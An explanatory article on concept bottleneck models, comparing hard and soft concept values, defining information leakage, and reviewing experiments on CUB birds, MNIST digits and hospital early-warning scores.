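# Hard and soft concepts in concept bottleneck models

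## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what are hard and soft concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two stages. The first stage estimates whether each of a list of human-named properties, called concepts, is present in an input such as a photograph. The second stage predicts the label from those estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include a black bill and a white breast, and the label is the species. Whoever builds the model fixes the list in advance and needs training data annotated with every concept as well as the label. The design is part of interpretable machine learning, which aims to build models whose predictions a person can follow and correct. Its current name comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

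The first stage can pass on its estimates as real numbers (soft concepts) or as zeros and ones (hard concepts). Soft concepts usually give more accurate labels, but they can carry information beyond what the concept names describe. Hard concepts limit this extra information but usually make the labels somewhat less accurate.

The input is x, the list of true concepts is c = (c₁, …, c_k), with each concept 0 or 1, and the label is y. The concept predictor g turns x into estimates ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f turns ĉ into a predicted label ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is therefore f(g(x)), and x affects ŷ only through ĉ.

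The black-billed cuckoo, a North American bird, closely resembles the yellow-billed cuckoo. If light glints off its bill in a photograph, the concept predictor might give "white breast" a probability of 0.97, "yellow bill" 0.8 and "black bill" 0.2. The label predictor would then use these numbers to output "yellow-billed cuckoo". A birder who sees in the photograph that the bill is dark can set "black bill" to 1 and "yellow bill" to 0. The label predictor runs again and outputs "black-billed cuckoo". Such a correction at test time is called an intervention. It edits a number inside the model and doesn't imply anything about cause and effect among real birds.

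Interventions depend on the label predictor receiving only the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that a predictor with direct access to the photograph could keep using the glinting bill after the birder had corrected the concept. In their experiments, they simulated the birder with the dataset's annotations. They corrected concepts in groups, because one answer about wing colour determines "red wing", "black wing" and "brown wing" together, and they corrected only concepts that were visible in the image.

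### Four values for the same concept

A neural network's raw output for a concept is a logit, a score that can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a probability. Either thresholding or sampling can then convert the probability to a 0 or 1. Thresholding gives 1 if the probability exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Sampling gives 1 with the predicted probability and 0 otherwise. The table shows all four forms for two "black bill" logits.

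| What the label predictor receives | Logit 0.4 | Logit 3.0 | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 0.4 | 3.0 | soft |
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.95 | soft |
| Thresholded value | 1 | 1 | hard |
| Sampled value | 1 in about 60 of 100 draws | 1 in about 95 of 100 draws | hard |

The logit and the probability hold the same information, since the sigmoid is reversible, but the choice between them affects both accuracy and interventions. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird classifier had a label error of 19.9% when its label predictor took logits as input and 22.4% when it took probabilities. They suspected that the squashing in the sigmoid made the network harder to optimise. Interventions worked better with probabilities, which a person can overwrite with 0 or 1. A logit has no natural "true" value, so the experimenters used the 5th percentile of the training logits for an absent concept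 and the 95th for a present one.

Thresholding erases the difference between the two columns of the table, while sampling preserves some of it, but only over many draws. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a hard model's prediction as the label predictor's average output over all possible binary concept lists, weighted by the probability that the concept predictor assigns to each list: p(y|x) = E[p(y|c)], with c drawn from p(c|x). They approximate this average with 200 draws.

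Suppose the label predictor gives "black-billed cuckoo" a probability of 0.9 when the bill concept is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0. If the concept's logit is 0.4, its probability is about 0.60. Thresholding sets the concept to 1, so the label probability is 0.90. Averaging over random draws of 0 or 1 gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, where the concept's probability serves only to weight the label predictor's outputs for 0 and 1. If the label predictor is a logistic regression, a soft model that uses it takes 0.60 as the input and gives 0.68.

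Papers differ on which operation makes a CBM hard. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) thresholds each concept, and when concepts are mutually exclusive, it sets the most probable one to 1 and the others to 0.

### Training is a separate choice

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two predictors. In independent training, the concept predictor learns c from x and the label predictor learns y from the true c, with no contact between them. In sequential training, the concept predictor comes first and the label predictor then learns from its outputs, so that it can adapt to the errors those outputs contain. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

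L = Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ],

where i runs over training examples and j over concepts, L_Y penalises wrong labels and L_C penalises wrong concepts. The weight λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches 0 the model becomes an ordinary network with no incentive to match the concepts, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential model. For birds, Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 0.01. Their joint model then misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training, and 17.5% for an ordinary network.

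"Soft" and "hard" describe what the label predictor receives when the model makes a prediction, not how the model was trained. Either kind can be trained independently, though the terms are easy to confuse with training schemes because hard models usually come from independent training and the most accurate soft ones from joint training. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for example, the label predictor sees true concepts in training and probabilities at test time. Havasi and colleagues list "soft independent" as a separate category, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo train it the same way as the hard model, so the same pair of trained networks can run as either a hard or a soft model. Comparing a hard independent model with a soft joint one therefore changes both the concept type and the training scheme. The distinction matters particularly for leakage, because a label predictor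 trained only on true zeros and ones has had no chance to learn what the fractions might encode. Accordingly, Havasi and colleagues say that leakage occurs in soft models with sequential or joint training.

### From attribute classifiers to bottlenecks

Computer-vision researchers built two-stage models of this kind, with soft values, well before the name existed. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "gray hair" or "eyeglasses" and compared their outputs for the two faces. These outputs were raw scores between −1 and 1. The final classifier used their size as well as their sign, because the researchers reasoned that a difference near 0, where a trait classifier switches between "absent" and "present", matters more than the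 same difference far from 0.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, put a layer of 85 attributes between images and 50 classes of animal. They wanted to recognise animals for which the system had no training images. A person describes a zebra as striped and four-legged, and the system looks for images that fit. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, describe the general pattern, in which each class has a "signature", typically of zeros and ones, while the attribute classifiers give uncertain scores for a new image. The soft independent model has the same mismatch between binary values and probabilities. Jayaraman and Grauman built the expected errors into training. If the "gray" detector fires on only 60% of gray things, then 0.6 of the elephant's signature goes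 down the "gray" branch of a decision tree and 0.4 goes down the other.

End-to-end networks soon overtook these early systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the idea by resizing one layer of a modern network to one unit per concept and adding the concept loss. Their sequential and joint bird classifiers passed concept logits to the label predictor, so the most accurate version of the model that gave the field its name used soft concepts.

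### Two datasets and two ways of counting correct concepts

Most of the experiments on birds use CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph came with 312 binary attributes, and each annotation came from a single crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds. One worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues made the labels consistent by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the photographed crows are annotated as having black wings, every crow is labeled that way. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. Later work has mostly followed this procedure.

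All training birds of one species in CUB share one list of concepts, even when the pictured bird is a female or juvenile with different plumage, or its belly is out of sight. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also describes how a single property such as wing colour becomes several yes-or-no concepts, one per colour. CUB's concepts are therefore strongly correlated by construction. In Koh and colleagues' other test case, knee X-rays, two patients with the same grade of arthritis can have different concepts.

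The other recurring dataset comes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Havasi and colleagues used 796,250 time steps from 17,289 patients to predict an early warning score, which hospitals use to spot patients who may be about to deteriorate. The input has 13 features, and the label has 16 classes, one for each score from 0 to 15. The records contain no concept annotations, so the researchers defined 22 synthetic concepts from five vital signs. Each concept adds points to the score, such as 3 for severe hypotension or 1 for a mild fever, so the full set of concepts determines the label.

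Researchers report concept accuracy in two ways. Per-concept accuracy is the average share of concepts that the model gets right. All-concepts accuracy, a far stricter measure, is the share of inputs on which the model gets every concept right. For the independent model on CUB, Koh and colleagues reported an average error of 3.4%, which is a per-concept accuracy of 96.6%. Havasi and colleagues replicated that setup and reported an all-concepts accuracy of 48.1% for their soft independent model.

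Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If errors on the 112 concepts were independent, 96.6% accuracy on each would leave only about 2% of photographs with no mistakes (0.966 to the power of 112). The observed 48% suggests that mistakes cluster in the same photographs, as one would expect when the model gives a bird that looks like the wrong species that species' whole list of concepts. Per-concept accuracy also overstates how well a model recognizes concepts when most concepts are absent from most images. In CUB, about one annotation in ten is positive, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would score about 90%.

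### Two definitions of leakage

Leakage occurs when the label predictor uses information in the concept values beyond the concepts themselves. Researchers measure it using entropy and conditional mutual information, two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H(Y), measures uncertainty about the label in bits. It is 0 when only one species is possible, 1 when two are equally likely, and about 7.6 when 200 are. The conditional entropy, H(Y|C), is the average uncertainty that remains once the true concepts are known. The conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C), is how much seeing the image as well would reduce that remaining uncertainty. When it is 0, the image adds no information about the label beyond the concepts, and the concept set is complete.

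In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) define leakage as the information that the predicted concept values Ĉ, rather than the image, hold about the label Y beyond the true concepts C, or I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C). If two equally common species share the same concepts, H(Y|C) is 1 bit for them, and if the soft values reduce the uncertainty to 0.3 bits, 0.7 bits have leaked. To estimate this, they train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from c and ĉ together, then subtract the second's average log loss from the first's. With imperfect classifiers, the estimate was sometimes negative, although the true quantity cannot be.

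The other definition uses the binarised predictions as its baseline. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as any information in the soft concepts that helps predict y and is "not present in hard representation". In the present notation this is I(Y;Ĉ|Ĉ_bin), where Ĉ_bin is the thresholded values. (Their formula has the same form as that of Makonnen and colleagues because they use the letter c for both the annotated concepts and the hard representation.) They estimate leakage with decision trees. A first tree sorts the examples by yes-or-no concepts as far as it can. If a soft value can then split one of the resulting groups further, the information gained counts as leakage.

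Other papers define leakage differently. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any information outside the concept set as leakage, whether or not it concerns the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage for each concept separately, as I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), which means that the concept's predicted value carries more information about the label than its true value does.

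Whether a model counts as leaking depends partly on the baseline. A thresholded model cannot leak relative to its own binarised predictions, because it passes on nothing else, but it can leak relative to the true concepts if its mistakes depend on the label. The choice of baseline also affects whether genuine uncertainty about a concept counts as leakage. A bill that is black with probability 0.95 makes the black-billed cuckoo more likely than one at 0.60, but both become 1 after thresholding. That difference concerns only the bill, yet it counts as leakage when the baseline is the binarised predictions, though not when it is the true concepts.

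The gap between the two is widest when the concept set is complete. The image then adds no information about the label beyond the true concepts. The predicted concepts are computed from the image, so they add none either, and I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero however the model was trained. Havasi and colleagues report harmful leakage on CUB and on the early warning score, even though they describe both concept sets as complete.

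## What extra information does a soft concept carry?

A soft concept can carry two kinds of extra information. The first is where the input lies relative to the boundary between "present" and "absent". A real-valued score contains some of this information even if the concept predictor never had access to the task labels. The second is the task label itself, which joint training can encode in small differences between scores.

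### Distance from the decision boundary

In the simplest concept predictor, the logit is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a bias, z = w·x + b. The points where z = 0 form a boundary between "present" and "absent". The distance from x to this boundary is |z|/‖w‖, so the logit's size is proportional to the distance and its sign gives the side. A thresholded concept keeps only the side. In a deep network, the same formula applies to the features in the last hidden layer, so the logit measures distance in that feature space rather than in pixel space.

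*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with four clusters of points on a plane, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is true of the upper two clusters and false of the lower two. From bottom to top, the clusters are labelled 0, 1, 0 and 1. Knowing whether the concept is true therefore doesn't help predict the label, because both labels are equally common in either case.

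Now suppose the logit is twice the height. The cluster centres get logits of −4, −2, 2 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.98. A label predictor can learn to output 1 for scores near 0.12 or 0.98 and 0 for scores near 0.02 or 0.88. In Lockhart and colleagues' experiment, the concept predictor learned only the concept. The label predictor then gave each point the majority label among the three training points with the most similar scores. It was right 85.6% of the time with soft concepts and 49.5% of the time with thresholded ones.

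The effect also appears with images. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used handwritten digits from MNIST, with the task of telling odd digits from even ones. The two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", but the training and test images included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and a label predictor that used only their true values would be right 50% of the time. A label predictor trained sequentially on the concept probabilities was right 69% of the time.

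The concept predictor only had to learn to answer "absent" every time, but its probabilities still varied with the shape of the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues compared them with the first principal component of the images, the direction in which the images differ most. An image's position along that direction had a correlation of −0.72 with its "is 4" score and −0.67 with its "is 5" score. That position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy, so the two scores were noisy measurements of a useful feature. Even concepts defined by random cuts through the space of images had a similar effect.

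Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with the concepts "is 3" and "is 4" and got 67.3% from soft concepts and 50.5% from thresholded ones. The setup is artificial because neither concept ever occurs, but it isolates the cause. The concepts held no information about the label, and the concept predictor had no label to encode. However, the label predictor had to train on the scores, because the true concepts would have given it only (0, 0).

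Mahinpei and colleagues also built a smaller example that shows how much of an input can pass through a concept layer. Each point has two features and exactly one of three concepts, and the boundary between the two labels cuts across the concepts. A network given the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, and one given the two features reached 99.3%. A sequential soft model reached 95.9%, although its concept predictor picked the right concept for only 87.0% of the points.

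Because the three concepts are mutually exclusive, only two of the three scores are independent, and two numbers are enough to describe the original point. When plotted, the scores formed a slightly distorted copy of the input data. A photograph has far more dimensions than CUB has concepts, so the scores can't preserve it in this way. But CUB's 112 real-valued scores can still hold much more information than 112 yes-or-no answers.

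### Logits and probabilities as channels

The 95.9% came from a concept predictor with linear outputs, which can take any value, as logits can. They weren't quite logits, because the network learned them by minimising squared error against 0 and 1. When Mahinpei and colleagues put a sigmoid on the outputs, label accuracy fell to 89.5%.

The sigmoid is reversible, so in theory it loses no information, but in practice it squeezes extreme values together. Logits of 0, 4 and 8 become probabilities of 0.50, 0.982 and 0.9997, so the first two are 0.48 apart and the last two only 0.018 apart. To separate the last two as clearly as the first two, a label predictor needs a weight about 27 times as large, and neural networks usually start training with small weights. Rounding also loses information, because in 32-bit arithmetic every logit above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1.

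Probabilities can therefore carry less extra information than logits, especially for concepts about which the predictor is confident. This is consistent with Koh and colleagues' finding that their joint bird classifier made fewer label errors with logits than with probabilities, although they didn't test whether leakage was the reason. The difference also makes label accuracy a poor guide to how relevant a soft model's concepts are. As Mahinpei and colleagues point out, the drop from 95.9% to 89.5% came from the choice of output function, while the concepts and labels stayed the same.

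### Codes that joint training creates

In sequential training, the label predictor can use only the information that happens to be in the scores. Joint training also changes the concept predictor and rewards it for putting more information in the scores. Havasi and colleagues explain this with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts are (1, 1) for every photograph and can't separate the two animals. But the concept predictor can learn to give cats the scores (0.9, 0.8) and dogs the scores (0.8, 0.9). The label predictor can then tell them apart by checking which score is higher. Thresholding turns both pairs into (1, 1) and removes the difference.

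The code lowers the total loss. Suppose that without it, the concept predictor gives 0.9 for both concepts on every photograph. The concept loss, the sum of −ln ĉ over the two concepts, is then 0.21, and the label loss is ln 2 = 0.69 because the label predictor can only guess. With the code, the concept loss rises to 0.33, but a label predictor that computes the probability of "cat" as σ(50 × (fur − tail)) gives the right animal a probability of 0.993, so the label loss falls to 0.007.

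The joint loss is the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, so the code lowers it whenever λ is below about 5.8. At λ = 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues chose for birds, the code adds about 0.001 to the joint loss through the concept term and reduces the label loss by almost 0.69. A smaller gap between the scores would add even less, though the label predictor would need larger weights to detect it.

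The code also means that an accurate intervention can cause a wrong prediction. If a person looks at a photograph of a dog and confirms that it has fur, the scores change from (0.8, 0.9) to (1, 0.9). This overwrites half of the code and makes "fur" higher than "tail", so the model outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.993.

Mahinpei and colleagues found such a code in an experiment with three independent random numbers. Each concept indicates whether one of the numbers is positive, and the label is 1 if at least two are. The model had only the first two concepts. These determine the label when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the third. The true values of the two concepts therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, which an ordinary network achieved with them. Jointly trained soft CBMs with the same two concepts exceeded 90% whenever λ was 0.1 or less.

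The scores for the two named concepts also carried information about the missing third concept. Each score predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC is the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it.

A researcher who posted work in progress on an online forum used CUB to study which concepts carry the extra information. The experiment used the original annotation of each photograph instead of one list per species, and started from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. Jointly trained models named the species correctly about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% for sequential ones. When the researcher replaced all predicted concepts with annotated ones, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint models and about 30% for the sequential ones.

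The researcher then compared the joint and sequential models' scores concept by concept. The scores differed most for low-entropy concepts, which are almost always absent or almost always present. A concept that appears in 1% of photographs has an entropy of 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a concept that appears in half of them. An accurate score for a low-entropy concept is nearly constant and gives the label predictor little information, so the score can carry other information instead. This evidence is indirect because a large difference shows that joint training changed a score, but not how much the change reveals about the species. The strength of the pattern also varied from model to model.

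In the forum experiment, two jointly trained models also used nearly the same code if they had started from the same pretrained network. The label predictor of one worked almost as well on the other's concept scores as on its own. Models that started from random weights did not share a code. This suggests that joint training partly amplifies distinctions that the pretrained network already makes. If so, the two sources of extra information are hard to separate in practice.

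### An upper limit on leakage

Leakage relative to the true concepts has a limit that the dataset sets, whatever the model. The concept predictor computes Ĉ from the image X, so for someone who already has the image, Ĉ adds nothing: H(Y|X,Ĉ,C) = H(Y|X,C). Extra information never increases average uncertainty, so H(Y|Ĉ,C) is at least as large as H(Y|X,Ĉ,C), and hence at least as large as H(Y|X,C). It follows that

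I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C) ≤ H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(Y;X|C).

The predicted concepts can leak at most the information about the label that the image contains and the true concepts don't. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, "fur" and "tail" leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. If the photograph always shows which animal it is, the limit is 1 bit, and the code above reaches it. In the experiment with three random numbers, two concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty in half of the cases and none in the other half, so the limit is half a bit.

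Makonnen and colleagues tested their leakage estimate on artificial data in which they could vary the room for extra information. Some input features determined the true concepts, while others added extra information to the concept scores and the label. As they assigned more features to the true concepts, leaving fewer for the extra information, the estimated leakage fell in nearly all configurations. Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200.

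If the concept set is complete, the limit is zero. Suppose the animal classifier gets a third concept, "retractable claws", which is true of cats and false of dogs. The true concepts now determine the label. The score for "fur" may still be higher for cats than for dogs, but the extra information it carries is now about the value of another concept in the set. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls this inter-concept leakage and defines it as I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), meaning the score for concept i carries more information about concept j than the true value of concept i does. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their joint model all three concepts, each score still predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65, although the concepts were independent.

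This explains how Havasi and colleagues could find harmful leakage with concept sets they describe as complete. The label predictor receives estimates of the concepts rather than their true values. Some estimates are wrong, and the predictor can use the fractions in one to make up for an error in another. If the model misses the claws, the code in "fur" and "tail" can still produce the right label, until someone corrects "fur" and so removes its part of the code.

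Complete concept sets are unusual outside benchmarks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* gives two reasons: annotating many concepts for every example is expensive, and it is hard to foresee which ones a task will need. Even for CUB, completeness depends on which annotations count as the true concepts. After the majority vote, each species has its own list of concepts, so the species-level concepts determine the label and the limit is zero. The limit is much higher for the annotations of individual photographs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained several kinds of classifier to predict the species from these annotations, and the best was right only 37.5% of the time, whereas the reported accuracies of widely used CBMs are above 70%.

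Leakage may not explain the whole difference. The crowdworkers' annotations contain mistakes, and a soft score can express degrees of a property that a yes-or-no annotation can't. But Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level concepts agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. A model that predicted only what is visible in each photograph would have a per-concept accuracy of about 82% against the species-level list. Koh and colleagues' model reached 96.6%, which suggests that it partly recognised the species and predicted that species' usual concepts.

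Saralajew and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recover the species from the concept scores alone, to find out which parts of the image supply the extra information. The classifier was correct 72% of the time when the concept predictor could use the whole photograph. When the predictor had to score each concept from a small patch of the image, accuracy fell to 43%, close to the accuracy possible from the annotations themselves.

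### Uncertainty or a hidden code?

A score of 0.8 for "fur" may mean that the animal is partly hidden and that 80% of such photographs show fur. It may also be one of two scores that together encode the label "dog". Havasi and colleagues point out that a person supervising the model can't tell which. Distinguishing the two requires comparing scores across many inputs to see how often the concept is present when the score is 0.8, and whether the score changes with the label when the concept stays the same.

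One can check the first of these by collecting the photographs that scored near 0.8 and counting how many show fur. If about 80% do, and the share also matches the score at other values, the predictor is calibrated. The "fur" and "tail" code fails this check because all the animals have fur. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrate their sequential models' scores by rescaling them before training the label predictor. They note that the probabilities from joint training don't correspond to the concept predictor's true confidence.

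But a calibrated score can also leak information. Suppose a concept predictor can recognise the animal but can't make out its fur, and annotators marked fur as visible in 95% of the cat photographs and 70% of the dog photographs. Its best estimates are 0.95 for every cat and 0.70 for every dog. These probabilities are correct, but they also identify the animal perfectly. Calibration also doesn't help much with scores close to 0 or 1, because it would take thousands of images at each score to show that "is 4" scores of 0.001 and 0.003 correspond to different frequencies.

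The distinction between uncertainty and code is therefore less clear than it sounds. Either kind of extra information can be useful, which is why *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls some leakage benign.

### Leakage in four architectures

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) compared leakage across four architectures on images of fictional robots. The researchers wrote the rule that assigns each robot to one of two types, so they knew which concepts mattered. They deliberately left the concept set incomplete. It covers only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots have one of the missing shapes.

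The four models tested were a standard soft CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM), ProbCBM and ECBM. CEM represents each concept by a learned vector instead of a single number, while ProbCBM uses a random vector with a Gaussian distribution. ECBM predicts the label from an encoding of the whole image unless someone intervenes. A leakage value of 0 in the table means that the measure found no leakage.

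| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage about other concepts | Label accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% |

CEM and ProbCBM, which use vectors, leaked about twice as much information about the label as the standard CBM and were more than eight percentage points more accurate. A vector can hold more extra information than a single score. ECBM predicts the label by a different route, so its concept scores don't have to carry extra information, and their near-zero leakage doesn't show that its labels rest on the concepts. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs, but the leakage values come from a single run, so the small difference in leakage between CEM and ProbCBM may be due to chance.

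Skirzyński and colleagues also tested directly whether label predictors depend on the fractions. They thresholded the predicted concepts at 0.5, which kept the model's "present" and "absent" answers but removed the fractions. The concept sets came from automated methods, such as concepts written by a language model or annotated by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Accuracy dropped by about as much as when they substituted the true concepts, which lowered the accuracy of the standard CBM with CLIP's annotations by 14.7 percentage points on average. They conclude that these models rely on leakage. However, the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from removing a code, because thresholding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concepts.

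## Does making concepts binary stop the leakage?

Thresholding erases the "fur" and "tail" code that separated cats from dogs, but binary values alone don't rule out leakage. They work best with independent training, because without it information about the label can still pass through mistakes in the concepts. Averaging over random draws can also leak information, sometimes even after independent training.

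### The case for binary concepts

A thresholded concept has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less if one value is much more common than the other. The label predictor never receives the rest of the information in the score, such as the distance from the decision boundary.

Independent training blocks a second route for leakage. The label predictor never receives the concept predictor's output during training, so it can't learn patterns peculiar to that output. The concept predictor is trained without the task labels, so training doesn't reward it for encoding them.

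Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a hard model as one that has both features, and they conclude that such a model can't leak "by definition". They use hard models to check two measures of leakage. To compute the first, they divide each concept's task leakage, I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y), by H(Y), set negative results to zero and average over all concepts. The second compares pairs of concepts in a similar way. Both scores stayed close to zero for hard models on every dataset tested. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, gave hard models about the same values as soft models that leaked heavily.

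These results support the two scores more than hard models, because Parisini and colleagues assumed from the start that hard models don't leak. The scores also measure only one or two concepts at a time. Suppose one predicted concept is set by a fair coin flip, and another always matches it for cats and never for dogs. Neither value alone gives any information about the animal, and the two are unrelated across the dataset. Both scores are therefore zero, even though the two values together identify the animal every time.

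A more general argument for binary values is that a correct thresholded prediction equals the true concept and so adds nothing to it. Relative to the true concepts, only mistakes can leak:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ H(Ĉ|C),

where H(Ĉ|C) is the remaining uncertainty about the predictions once the true concepts are known. If the concept predictor makes no mistakes, this is zero. A soft model has no such guarantee, since its scores can all fall on the right side of 0.5 and still contain a code.

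The limit on leakage is strict for a few accurate concepts but loose for a long list of them. A concept that is wrong in 3.4% of photographs, the average error of Koh and colleagues' independent bird model, can leak at most 0.21 bits. For 112 such concepts the limit is 24 bits, more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species.

### How much a list of binary concepts can carry

K binary concepts have up to 2^K combinations of values. Eight concepts are enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own combination, and 14 are enough for each of its 11,788 photographs. CUB has 112 concepts, so limiting each concept to one bit hardly restricts how much information they can carry together.

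The number of combinations that occur depends on the data. If each concept is a straight cut through the data, K cuts divide a line into at most K + 1 segments and a plane into at most 1 + K + K(K − 1)/2 regions. Ten cuts therefore give at most 11 segments or 56 regions. They can produce all 1,024 combinations only if the data has at least ten dimensions.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested how much such cuts reveal even when they mean nothing to a person. They used 500 images each of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 for training and the same number for testing. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, so guessing would be right half the time. To create a concept, they gave each of an image's 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1 and added up the weighted pixel values. The concept was true if the sum fell below a random cut-off within the range of sums for the training images.

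For the soft version, one network learned to predict these concepts and a second learned to predict the label from the first network's scores. For the hard version, the label network appears to have received the true binary value of each concept instead of a prediction. The table shows the average label accuracy over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
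| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.31% | 71.57% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.19% | 80.62% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.18% | 89.68% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% | 14.1 |

Hard concepts carried less information than soft ones at every list length, but still far more than expected by chance. A similar network given the pixels directly was right 99% of the time. The soft models kept approaching that figure as the list grew, while the hard models barely improved between 50 and 100 concepts.

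The design may explain why the hard models levelled off. Because no weight was negative, each sum mostly measured how much ink the digit contained, and the cuts were nearly parallel. A hundred parallel cuts produce at most 101 slices. The amount of ink helps with this task, since a 0 usually takes more ink than a 1, but it can't separate all the even digits from the odd ones.

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may affect concept models whatever form the concepts take. But under the earlier definitions of leakage, a model that receives the true concepts doesn't leak, because each value encodes only which side of a cut the image is on. The experiment instead shows that a hard model's label accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts are meaningful, because the answers to a long list of arbitrary yes-or-no questions can also predict the label.

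Later papers give conflicting accounts of this experiment's result. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write that hard concepts caused significantly more leakage than soft ones, the opposite of the result in the table. Makonnen and colleagues correctly report that leakage was weaker with hard concepts, and they chose soft concepts for their own experiments for that reason.

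*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a theoretical result that helps explain why soft values do so much better on long lists of concepts. A network represents each image as an embedding, a list of d numbers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes in the embeddings, soft scores on a number of random concepts proportional to d are enough to keep them separable with high probability. This is because each soft score is a projection of the embedding, and d independent projections determine all d numbers. A binary concept shows only which side of a threshold the score falls on, so the same number of binary concepts can't reconstruct the embedding exactly.

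The paper's proposed remedy is to arrange the concepts in a tree, so that each decision uses only the concepts at its own node. With m nodes, keeping the classes separable then takes about m times as many random concepts.

How much information a list of concepts can hold matters for CUB, where all photographs of a species share one list of true concepts. Thresholding doesn't stop a concept predictor from recognising the species and outputting that species' list. Independent training doesn't stop it either, because the label predictor has learned to match exactly those lists to species. This isn't leakage relative to the species-level concepts, but the binary values still give the label predictor more information than a person could check in the photograph.

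### What averaging over random draws lets through

Havasi and colleagues' hard model samples binary concept values from their predicted probabilities instead of thresholding those probabilities. It averages the label predictor's output over 200 random samples, so the result still depends on the probabilities.

The "fur" and "tail" code illustrates the difference. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that cats have the scores (0.9, 0.8), dogs have (0.8, 0.9), and the two animals are equally common. Suppose also that the label predictor has learned from random draws of these scores and gives the correct probability of "cat" for each combination.

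| Draw (fur, tail) | Frequency for a cat | Frequency for a dog | Probability of "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| (0, 1) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| (0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

A single draw gives the model little information. In 74% of cases the draw is (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the model can only guess. The other two combinations point to the right animal in 18% of cases and to the wrong one in 8%, so the accuracy is 0.18 + 0.74/2 = 55%.

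For a cat, about 36 of 200 draws will be (1, 0) and about 16 will be (0, 1). The difference of 20 has a standard deviation of about 7, so the averaged prediction favours the right animal more than 99% of the time.

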